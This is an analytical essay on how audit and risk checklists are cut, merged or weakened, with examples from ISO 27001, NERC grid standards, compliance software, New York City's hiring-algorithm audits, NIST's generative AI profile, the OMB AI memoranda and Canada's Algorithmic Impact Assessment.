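ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify companies against it. Its 2022 revision cut the list of controls from 114 to 93. The tables in the companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002:2022, match each old control to a new one:

| Change | Controls before | Controls after |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate, some with new names or wording | 58 | 58 |
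| Merged | 56 | 24 |
| Deleted outright | 0 | 0 |
| Added | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 114 | 93 |

The mergers reduced the number of controls by 32, and the additions increased it by 11. In one merger, three controls on recording events, protecting those records and logging administrators' actions became one control on logging. As with the Joint Commission's mergers, an auditor may now report one finding instead of three. The additions, which include cloud services, secure coding and threat intelligence, cover matters that had no control of their own.

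The tables make it easy to check that no subject was lost, but they contain no failure rates, so they can't show whether the right controls were merged. Certificates were already hard to compare before the revision. A company decides which controls apply to it and has to justify leaving any out, so two certified companies may have implemented different sets.

### Paragraph 81 and the electric grid

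The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for US power companies, set out more detailed criteria for deleting items than NIST did. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves NERC's standards. In March 2012, FERC accepted a NERC plan to handle lower-risk violations without a formal penalty notice. In paragraph 81 of that order, FERC reasoned that if many violations posed little risk, some requirements probably gave little protection or duplicated others. It invited NERC to propose which requirements to remove.

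Under NERC's *Paragraph 81 Criteria*, a requirement qualifies for retirement only if it does "little, if anything" for the reliable operation of the grid. It must also meet at least one of seven descriptions:

- administrative
- data collection or retention
- documentation
- reporting
- periodic updates
- commercial or business practice
- redundant

Reviewers then consider seven more points, including the requirement's official risk rating and whether NERC had treated violations of it as minor. A low risk rating isn't enough by itself to justify retiring a requirement. NERC warns against retiring one that other protections depend on, and statistics on single items don't show that dependence.

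The Joint Commission looked for requirements that hospitals rarely failed, whereas NERC also considered how much harm a failure could do. NERC's approach is better in principle, because a requirement that companies often violate without consequences is a stronger candidate for deletion than one they always meet. But large blackouts usually involve several failures at once, so a violation that did no harm on 50 ordinary days might matter on a day when two power lines had already failed.

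FERC's *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the removal of 34 requirements from 19 standards. That count includes eight cybersecurity requirements twice because they appeared in two versions of the standards, so there were 26 distinct requirements. All seven organisations that commented, including trade associations and grid operators, supported the proposal, but FERC had suggested the cuts before they did.

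FERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal To Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013) gives reasons for each deletion, some of them convincing. One deleted item required login screens to show a notice about appropriate use, which many devices couldn't display. Another required grid operators to confirm each year that their plan for restoring power had not changed, although they already had to submit the plan every year.

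Other deletions are more debatable. Owners of power lines and generators previously had to let grid operators and planners review how they calculated their equipment's ratings, the limits on how much power it can safely carry. They also had to answer written comments within 45 days. NERC called this an administrative task because owners never had to change their methods in response, and FERC agreed. Owners must still document their methods, but outsiders lost one way to notice mistakes in them.

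FERC also reversed itself on a requirement for automatically controlled reserve power. It had rejected the argument that the requirement was redundant, but in 2013 it accepted NERC's explanation that operators couldn't meet a separate performance standard for long without such reserves. That is plausible, but the standard may reveal missing reserves only after performance has begun to suffer.

### What happened to the next round of cuts

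NERC began a larger review in 2017 and in 2019 asked FERC to retire 77 requirements, one of which it later withdrew from the request. FERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020) approved 18 of the remaining 76 and postponed a decision on 56 that mainly concerned the commercial use of power lines. By then, an industry body had prepared business standards on the same subjects. MRO's *FERC Order 902 Retires Six NERC Modeling Data and Analysis* reports that in 2023 FERC retired the six grid standards concerned.

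The last two requirements obliged owners to share equipment ratings. Trade associations argued for retiring them because FERC had retired a similar requirement in its first round of deletions, in 2013. FERC accepted the case for retiring one but not the other. A power line can carry only as much as its weakest component allows, so when two companies own a line together, each needs to know about the other's components. NERC argued that other standards already covered this information, but FERC compared the texts and found that those standards didn't require owners to give it to each other.

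One commenter, Jonathan Appelbaum, defended part of this requirement because it supported reliability "under very limited circumstances and very limited locations". A review of average benefits tends to remove such items.

FERC's comparison shows that some deletions can be justified without failure data, since anyone can check whether two requirements overlap by reading them side by side. Claiming that a requirement does little for reliability, however, means predicting what will happen once it is gone. Of these revisions, paragraph 81 is the best grounded in evidence about failures because NERC used violation records and risk ratings, but its decisive criterion still depends on expert judgment.

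The 2020 order describes the retirements of 2013 but gives no figures on outages or violations since then. Outage figures might not reveal much about the effect of the retirements, because large blackouts are rare and have several causes. A more sensitive check would compare how often auditors found wrong equipment ratings before and after outsiders lost their right to review the rating methods.

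One change FERC approved in 2020 may make such learning harder, because it removed the fixed timetable for companies to identify why protective equipment, which disconnects faulty parts of the grid, has operated wrongly. NERC argued that companies could investigate more effectively under their own procedures. The change may avoid pointless paperwork, but these investigations also produce the evidence that a later review would need.

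### One answer copied to ten questions

Many organisations told NIST that they felt overwhelmed by the number of security frameworks. Compliance software addresses this by letting a company answer a question once and reusing the answer wherever a similar question appears. The standards don't get shorter and every item still has an answer, but the answers are no longer independent.

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examined this problem. They inspected the code of CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms for small and medium-sized companies that they describe as their own tools. When a user saves an answer, the software does the following:

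1. It finds every question linked to the first one, either directly or through a chain of other questions.
2. It writes the same answer to all of them.
3. It attaches a copy of the same evidence to each answer.

People create some of the links, and an AI service suggests others. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an AI assistant that drafts answers to several similar questions, and the user can accept all the answers at once.

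The paper estimates the number of compliance claims that result from one answer as

1 + k × (F − 1)

where F is the number of frameworks and k is the average number of linked questions in each additional framework. With four frameworks and three links, one answer supports ten claims.

In the paper's example, a company says that its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities and attaches a scan of its software. The platform copies the "yes" to three more questions, each similar to the one before it. The last question is quite different from the first, because it asks whether the company's products are free of known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of three product components, all four answers rest on the same mistake. Even if the first answer is correct, the last can be false, because a company can list a vulnerability in its risk assessment without having fixed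 it.

Copying answers can greatly reduce the chance of detecting a badly run company. Suppose each of ten questions has a 30% chance of exposing one. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the company is 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If all ten are copies of one answer, the chance is still 30%. Copying also makes the answers look reassuringly consistent, because it removes contradictions, such as a "yes" in one framework and a "no" in another, that would give an assessor a reason to investigate.

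Copying does little harm when the questions in two frameworks really mean the same thing, and it saves small companies a lot of work and prevents accidental inconsistencies.

Kekatos and colleagues scored 13 tools on six aspects of their design, such as whether a person must approve each copied answer and whether the software compares answers with automatic monitoring data. The two EU platforms scored lowest, which the paper attributes to their aim of saving small companies work. Large enterprise systems scored higher because they combine more automatic monitoring with stricter approval. The scores for the 11 commercial tools are based on public product pages and a market analysis, so a tool may have safeguards that its scores don't reflect.

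The study also scored only designs, so it didn't measure how often users accept a wrong copied answer or whether AI drafts make answers more favourable. The estimate of ten claims is an upper bound that depends on how many links a company's system actually contains.

The paper sets out how to measure these effects but reports no results. Researchers could count how many claims rest on each piece of evidence, compare the time users spend on answers with and without AI, and ask the AI assistant the same questions under neutral and favourable instructions. CYBERFORT has 109 users at 43 organisations, enough for a first look at how people use it. To find out how many copied answers are false, researchers would also have to check a sample against the companies' systems.

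## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which made the city the first jurisdiction to require outside audits of such software for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

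An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer that publishes a bad result can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

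This audit can miss a discriminatory tool if the tool falls outside the legal definition, the employer decides that the law doesn't apply, or the audit doesn't measure the kind of discrimination involved.

### How the definition narrowed

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the amended bill that became law, covers any computational process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers' lawyers read this definition as broad. In *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools*, Freedberg, Ray and Paretti expected the law to make many tools hard or even infeasible to use.

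DCWP published its first draft rules in September 2022, revised them in December and held a second hearing in January 2023, according to CIO Dive. The final version, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2023), followed in April. Under these rules a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
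- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgement

Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different obligations. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that gives the score 45% and an interview 55% does not need one, even though the score counts for more.

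One change from the draft widened the rules' coverage. The draft covered only techniques that developers refine with training and testing data or with cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training. The law firm Proskauer noted that the final rules dropped that condition, which brought in simpler statistical tools, but kept the narrow reading of "substantially assist".

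In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 public comments from January 2023. The commenters included 13 civil-society organisations, seven software developers, three hiring platforms, six employment law firms and four audit firms. Labour unions were poorly represented. Vendors and platforms called the law too broad and onerous, while civil-society groups warned that companies would evade it. Many of those groups wanted DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test, but industry wanted to keep it, and it was kept. One platform asked to replace the independent auditor with an internal team, but the requirement for an independent auditor stayed.

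The match between industry's requests and the final definition is weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks. The phrase "substantially assist" comes from the law, so DCWP could interpret it but not delete it. The three conditions were already in the draft, so the January comments can't have produced them. Interviews by Groves and colleagues with 17 auditors and other experts provide better evidence. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted described lobbying by AI vendors and large employers to weaken the definition. However, the interviewees are anonymous, and some of the researchers had filed comments on the civil-society side.

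The narrow definition can't reflect lessons from audits under the law, because none had been done yet. Concern about the expense to employers explains only part of it, since a definition meant to reduce that expense would exempt small firms or cheap tools. This one exempts any employer that gives some other criterion at least as much weight as the tool's output.

### What an impact ratio can and can't reveal

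The audit compares *selection rates*, the share of each group that a tool moves forward. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is

(40 / 100) / (50 / 100) = 0.8

US regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool narrowly satisfies that rule.

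Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. They do not have to examine age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues, drawing on the earlier analysis of the comments, attribute this omission partly to industry lobbying. Nearly every audit they reviewed covered only the required groups.

The same 200 applicants show what such an audit can miss. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are 40 or older:

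| | Men selected | Women selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 42 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 75 of 100 |
| 40 or older | 8 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 15 of 100 |
| All ages | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2, but the published audit contains only the bottom row and shows 0.8. This kind of fault has occurred in practice. The first US government case on discrimination by hiring software, settled in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

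Impact ratios also don't show whether a tool picks people who can do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, argues that civil rights law requires this of any screening device. A useless tool that scored applicants at random would select men and women at nearly equal rates, giving an impact ratio close to 1. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it.

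For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33. An earlier version of DCWP's measure used average scores, which could have picked up some of that difference.

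Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that pooling hides differences between positions. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another, each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, for a ratio of 1.

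Missing data also makes the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected up to November 2024, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation. If the first example also included 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would be 1. When unknown applicants can be assigned in such extreme ways, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate a range might be below 0.8. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure was 28%. Auditors may also omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which mostly affects Indigenous applicants.

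Even so, the audits show some disparities. In 53% of them, at least one published ratio was below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none by sex alone.

### Employers that posted nothing

The main evidence on how many employers comply comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of 511 that was mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students acted like job seekers and spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

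| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students couldn't find notices that employers send only after somebody applies, and they missed audits that two employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them. The sample also leans towards professional jobs.

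A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring algorithm, may use one outside the law's definition, or may have an audit it hasn't posted. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer has complied. The 14 audits would represent about half of the employers that needed one if 10% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, but only about a tenth if 50% did.

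The employers' replies suggest that employers often exempt themselves from the law. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, though the researchers couldn't check these claims and those that answered may not be typical. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another used automated tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York, so the law may change what employers do without producing audits.

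Employers have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. One continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and only if the city finds out. A published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

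Only nine (2%) of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. The auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, break the four-fifths rule, so employers may be withholding bad results, but the 2% is weak evidence of this. The 386 ratios came from just 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ = 0.50), which is close to the 53% in the later and larger collection. The published audits are therefore less reassuring than the 2% makes them seem.

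### The state's re-examination of the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies whose posted audits DCWP had already reviewed, much like the federal re-inspections of hospitals. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

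These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Auditors had already told Groves and colleagues that some employers had their own staff do the audit and called it independent because another department was responsible.

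If all 17 violations are real and include the one DCWP found, it detected 1 of 17, or about 6%. If only half of the other 16 are real, it detected 1 of 9, or about 11%. Both figures are rough because the violations are only "potential" and several may belong to the same company. The passage of time is unlikely to explain the low detection rate, since most of these faults are in documents. The Comptroller also found that DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which is a plausible cause.

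All 32 companies had posted an audit, which is how DCWP knew about them. The comparison therefore measures only how well the city checks employers that post audits. To find employers that had not posted one, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also rarely know that software has scored them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

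DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

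DCWP thus agreed to improve its checks on employers that post audits but refused the step most likely to reach the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 employers use a discriminatory tool. If the definition covers 40 of them and a quarter of those post an audit, DCWP has ten audits to review. If half of those ten tools discriminate only by age or disability, which the audit doesn't measure, only five audits can reveal the problem. Even a perfect review of posted audits would miss the other 95 employers.

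Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. These resources could help it find employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt, but they don't widen the definition or add age and disability to the audit. In *Local Law No. 25 of 2026*, the City Council also ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

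Connecticut has adapted New York's model in a law that takes effect in October 2027. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the law's definition of covered tools as broad, because it includes tools whose output is a substantial factor in a decision, even if that output doesn't outweigh every other criterion. But the law requires only notices, not bias audits. It also omits a requirement, included in earlier versions of the bill, that employers tell people the main reasons for a decision against them. Those explanations might have exposed a tool that judged applicants on something irrelevant to the job.

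## Government AI risk checklists in the United States and Canada

In 2024 and 2025, the US government shortened two of its AI risk checklists, one for any organisation that works with generative AI and one for federal agencies. But Canada's questionnaire for its own departments has grown.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and 72 subcategories. A *profile* adapts the framework to one technology or setting. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed NIST to write a profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content.

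NIST's April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile listed 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI*. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), came out in July. It also lists 12 risks but only 212 actions, at least 47% fewer than the draft. Of these, 58 are under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage.

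The cut was uneven. NIST numbered the actions within each subcategory, so the highest number that a commenter cited gives a minimum for the draft:

| Subcategory | Actions in draft | Actions in final text |
|---|---|---|
| Security and resilience (Measure 2.7) | 25 | 9 |
| Privacy (Measure 2.10) | at least 14 | 3 |
| Transparency and accountability (Measure 2.8) | at least 13 | 4 |
| Third parties (Govern 6.1) | at least 15 | 10 |
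| Legal risks of components (Map 4.1) | at least 12 | 10 |

Nobody scores an organisation against the profile. An action helps detect a fault only if it prompts the organisation to look for something it would otherwise have missed.

### What happened to 17 security actions

OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, reproduced all 25 draft actions on security and resilience in its comments. NIST kept eight of them, some with new wording, and added one. Comparing the other 17 with the whole of the final text gives this result:

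| Fate of the deleted action | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another action covers the same ground | 7 | Monitoring deployed systems for security risks; reviewing incident response procedures |
| Another action covers part of it | 5 | Tracking access and changes to training data; measuring response times to incidents |
| No counterpart | 5 | Measuring downtime; checking that security documents are complete |

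Another reader might put two or three actions in different rows. Mergers are also hard to tell from duplicates, because an action's counterpart in the final text may already have been elsewhere in the draft.

Some of the actions that NIST deleted were plainly duplicates. Two were about organisations keeping up with new security threats, and one action in the final text covers both. Two others were about checking whether their security documents were complete, and no action in the final text covers that.

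Most of the five lost actions probably would have done little to expose a dangerous system. One was to count the users who had finished a training course, and another was to measure response times under different loads. The profile also refers readers to the general framework and its Playbook, a companion set of suggestions, and says that both already apply to generative AI. An organisation that follows all three documents therefore loses less than the count of five suggests.

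The eight surviving actions lost some content too. The first originally recommended assessing a list of security risks, auditing suppliers, and auditing the AI system and its plugins for malware and unauthorised access. The final version keeps only the risk assessment. A separate action still recommends testing for risks from suppliers, but it drops the word "audit". Hunton's *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks* describes a draft privacy action that called for periodic audits as well as monitoring, while the final text calls only for monitoring. Just one of the 212 final actions mentions auditing, and it recommends real-time auditing tools only "where they can be demonstrated" to help.

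The final text still includes outside checks under other names. It recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk and advises organisations not to let a model's developers run the structured feedback exercises on it. But "evaluation" is a looser term than "audit", so an organisation can meet the recommendation with a much lighter examination.

### The minimum that disappeared

The draft marked some subcategories as "foundational" and told organisations to treat the actions in them as "the minimum set of actions to be taken". The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, counted more than 315 such actions (SIIA (2024)). The final text has no foundational label, and it describes every action as a suggestion that organisations can decide whether to apply.

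This change may matter more than the deletions. A customer could have asked a supplier which of the draft's minimum actions it had skipped. Under the final text, a supplier that has taken 30 of the 212 actions can claim to follow the profile as truthfully as one that has taken 200.

However, a minimum of 315 actions was hardly workable. Even at two hours per action, the list would take one person almost four months, and many actions, such as testing a model for bias, take far longer. A small company that only uses somebody else's chatbot couldn't carry out many of them at all. For example, it can't document the origin of training data it has never seen.

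Several commenters proposed sorting the list instead of shortening it. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* recommended labelling each action as core or non-core, because the hundreds of actions marked foundational were still too many to prioritize. SIIA asked NIST to adjust the minimum to each system's risk and to separate developers' duties from users' duties. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, asked for categories and for smaller, more achievable steps, which would have made the list longer. A short core list would have kept a minimum that customers could check. NIST instead removed the foundational label and about half of the actions.

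### Which comments NIST followed

NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft, from companies such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as well as from trade associations, universities, civil-society groups and AI safety organisations. SIIA's submission is especially useful for testing whether lobbying shaped the cuts, because its appendix names 52 actions and two whole subcategories that SIIA wanted NIST to refine.

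One of the named actions recommended techniques to make results reproducible, including sharing data and documenting experiments. SIIA objected that sharing data could create security risks and expose valuable intellectual property. The action no longer appears. Parts of it remain elsewhere, such as documenting a model's design and evaluation data, but not the advice to share data, which was the part that would have helped outsiders repeat a developer's tests.

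The lobbying explanation fits the security actions less well. SIIA named only one of the 25, the count of users who had completed training, and NIST deleted it. But NIST also deleted 16 that SIIA had not named. SIIA said its list was incomplete, so it may still have influenced those deletions.

SIIA also doubted that the technology for *content provenance*, which records where a piece of digital content came from and who changed it, was ready for so many recommendations. NIST doesn't seem to have followed that advice. Of the 25 security actions, it kept five of the 12 that mentioned provenance (42%) and three of the 13 that didn't (23%). These numbers are small, but they fit better with NIST's own explanation that its public working group had concentrated on four subjects, including provenance.

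OpenPolicy's comments had the clearest influence on the final text, and they made it longer. OpenPolicy suggested adding "autonomous agents", "model theft" and "AI inference, bypass, extraction" to the list of threats that organisations should assess, and all of these terms appear in the final version. NIST also added "inference, bypass, extraction" to the action on security metrics. OpenPolicy works with start-ups that sell AI security products, so its clients could gain from a longer list of threats. The additions may still be right, since model theft is a real danger.

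Requests for new subjects were less successful. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked NIST to add six risks, including loss of control, deception and election interference. NIST kept the number of risks at 12, explaining that it had focused on risks with existing evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule kept the list manageable in 2024, but it also means that an organisation working through all 212 actions in 2026 gets little help checking whether a model evades its developers' control. The closest actions concern shutting a system down, and SIIA had asked NIST to refine both subcategories that contain them.

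NIST made most of the cuts to reduce burden and avoid repeating the general framework. Lobbying is a plausible cause of a few others. NIST can't have learned from experience which actions to drop, because it approved the final text 53 days after the comment deadline, and nobody had used the draft long enough to record which actions exposed faults.

### Deletion by subject

A change of political priorities is a fourth possible reason for deleting items. Unlike burden, lobbying and learning, it leads the owner to choose a subject to remove before considering how burdensome each item is or what it detects.

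President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan set no deadline. The stated reason was that AI systems should be objective and free from what the plan called social engineering agendas. It didn't argue that these parts of the framework were expensive to follow or had failed to find problems.

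The recommendation concerns the framework. If NIST also applied it to the generative AI profile, a narrow reading would affect few of the profile's 212 actions. Three mention misinformation by name, three concern environmental effects such as energy use, and a handful involve using diverse teams or test groups.

If read broadly, it could affect most of the profile. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. About a third of the actions are tagged "information integrity", which covers misinformation, and about a quarter are tagged "harmful bias and homogenization". Together with the environmental actions, these make up more than half of the list. Many of them also serve other purposes. An action tagged for information integrity may help a bank recognise a forged video of a customer, and one tagged for bias may reveal that a medical chatbot makes more mistakes in Spanish than in English.

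Deleting a word therefore does little harm if the test behind it remains. An organisation can still measure whether its model works equally well for different groups, even if the guide doesn't call this equity. Removing the prompt to make that comparison is dangerous, because average accuracy can hide a gap between groups. A model that is right 95% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 60% of the time for the rest has an overall accuracy of 91.5%.

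The main argument for the instruction is that a technical standard should cover only matters its users broadly agree on. What counts as misinformation is often a political question, and a government agency that encourages companies to suppress it may threaten free speech. This is a serious objection to some uses of the framework, but a weaker one to measuring error rates, which doesn't require taking a view on which statements a company should suppress.

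### The rules for federal agencies

Biden's order also led to binding rules for the government's own AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10. The memorandum created two categories of AI. *Safety-impacting* AI could endanger people, infrastructure or the environment, for example by controlling a dam. *Rights-impacting* AI could affect matters such as a person's liberty, benefits or job. Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for both categories and another six for rights-impacting AI.

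In April 2025 OMB replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, which has a single category, *high-impact* AI, and seven practices. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The older definitions also used the phrase "principal basis", so merging the categories doesn't by itself exempt many systems.

| Practice in M-24-10 | Applied to | In M-25-21 |
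|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Both | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Both | Kept |
| Independent evaluation | Both | Part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Both | Kept |
| Regular risk evaluation | Both | Merged into monitoring |
| Mitigation of new risks | Both | Merged into monitoring |
| Staff training | Both | Kept |
| Human oversight | Both | Kept |
| Plain-language public notice | Both | Dropped |
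| Assessment of fairness and discrimination | Rights | Dropped as a separate practice |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights | Dropped as a separate practice |
| Public feedback | Rights | Kept for all high-impact AI |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Rights | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | Rights | Kept for all high-impact AI |
| Choice to opt out | Rights | Dropped |

OMB kept seven practices, merged three into others and dropped five. The change is small for safety-impacting AI, for which the new rules add public feedback and appeals. The larger losses all concern AI that affects people's rights.

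Agencies must still consider civil rights when they assess and monitor a system, and laws against discrimination still apply. But it is easier to answer a general question about civil rights with a paragraph of reassurance than to meet an explicit duty to look for differences between groups that way. An agency could test a benefits system, find that it is 95% accurate and never calculate the error rate for disabled applicants.

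The loss of notice may do more damage to detection, because it weakens the appeals process that OMB kept. People can appeal only if they know about a decision and suspect that something went wrong with it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants, and 20% of those who learn of the AI's role appeal, compared with 5% of those who don't. The agency would receive 200 appeals with notice and 50 without it. If it judged the system by the number of appeals, it would see a drop of three quarters even though the system had not improved. New York had a similar problem enforcing its hiring law.

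One declared aim of M-25-21 was to reduce burden, and it told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using AI. That aim can explain the mergers and perhaps the loss of the opt-out, which forces an agency to keep a second process running. It explains the loss of notice less well, since adding a sentence to a letter the agency already sends takes little work. The deletion of both practices on discrimination came soon after the new administration ended federal diversity programmes, and fits political priorities better than an effort to reduce burden.

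Here too, OMB had little experience to draw on when it replaced the old practices, because the deadline for agencies to comply with them, December 2024, was only four months earlier. The new memorandum, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to put the new practices in place. Under both memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, and the agency largely judges for itself whether a system belongs in the category the practices cover.

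### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the public service, introduced this requirement in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Each department answers the questions itself and publishes the result.

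An early version of the questionnaire had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. Later versions have 65 and 41, an increase of 31% overall. Some of the added questions are about why the department wants to automate the decision and how the system might affect people with disabilities.

The risk answers add up to a raw score, which the questionnaire expresses as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. The result determines the impact level:

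| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

Higher levels have stricter requirements. From Level II upwards, the department needs a peer review by outside or independent experts. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

Suppose a visa application system is scored on a questionnaire with 200 risk points and 50 mitigation points, round numbers chosen for illustration. The system scores 108 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. If the department gives itself 41 mitigation points (82%), it deducts 15% of the 108 risk points, leaving 91.8, or 46%. The system drops to Level II and may refuse an application without an official's decision. If the department gives itself two fewer mitigation points (39, or 78%), there is no deduction and the system stays at Level III, where a human has to be involved.

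The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is near the bottom of its level's range. A Level III system drops to Level II only if its raw score is about 59% or less (50 / 0.85). A department with a system that close to the threshold has a strong reason to answer the mitigation questions generously.

Adding questions can also lower a system's level, because the levels depend on percentages. Suppose the Treasury Board adds questions worth 40 risk points, and the visa system scores eight of them. Its total rises to 116 out of 240, or 48%, and it falls to Level II without any mitigation. The answers are now more informative because the department has disclosed more risks, but the department's duties, which depend on the level, are less strict.

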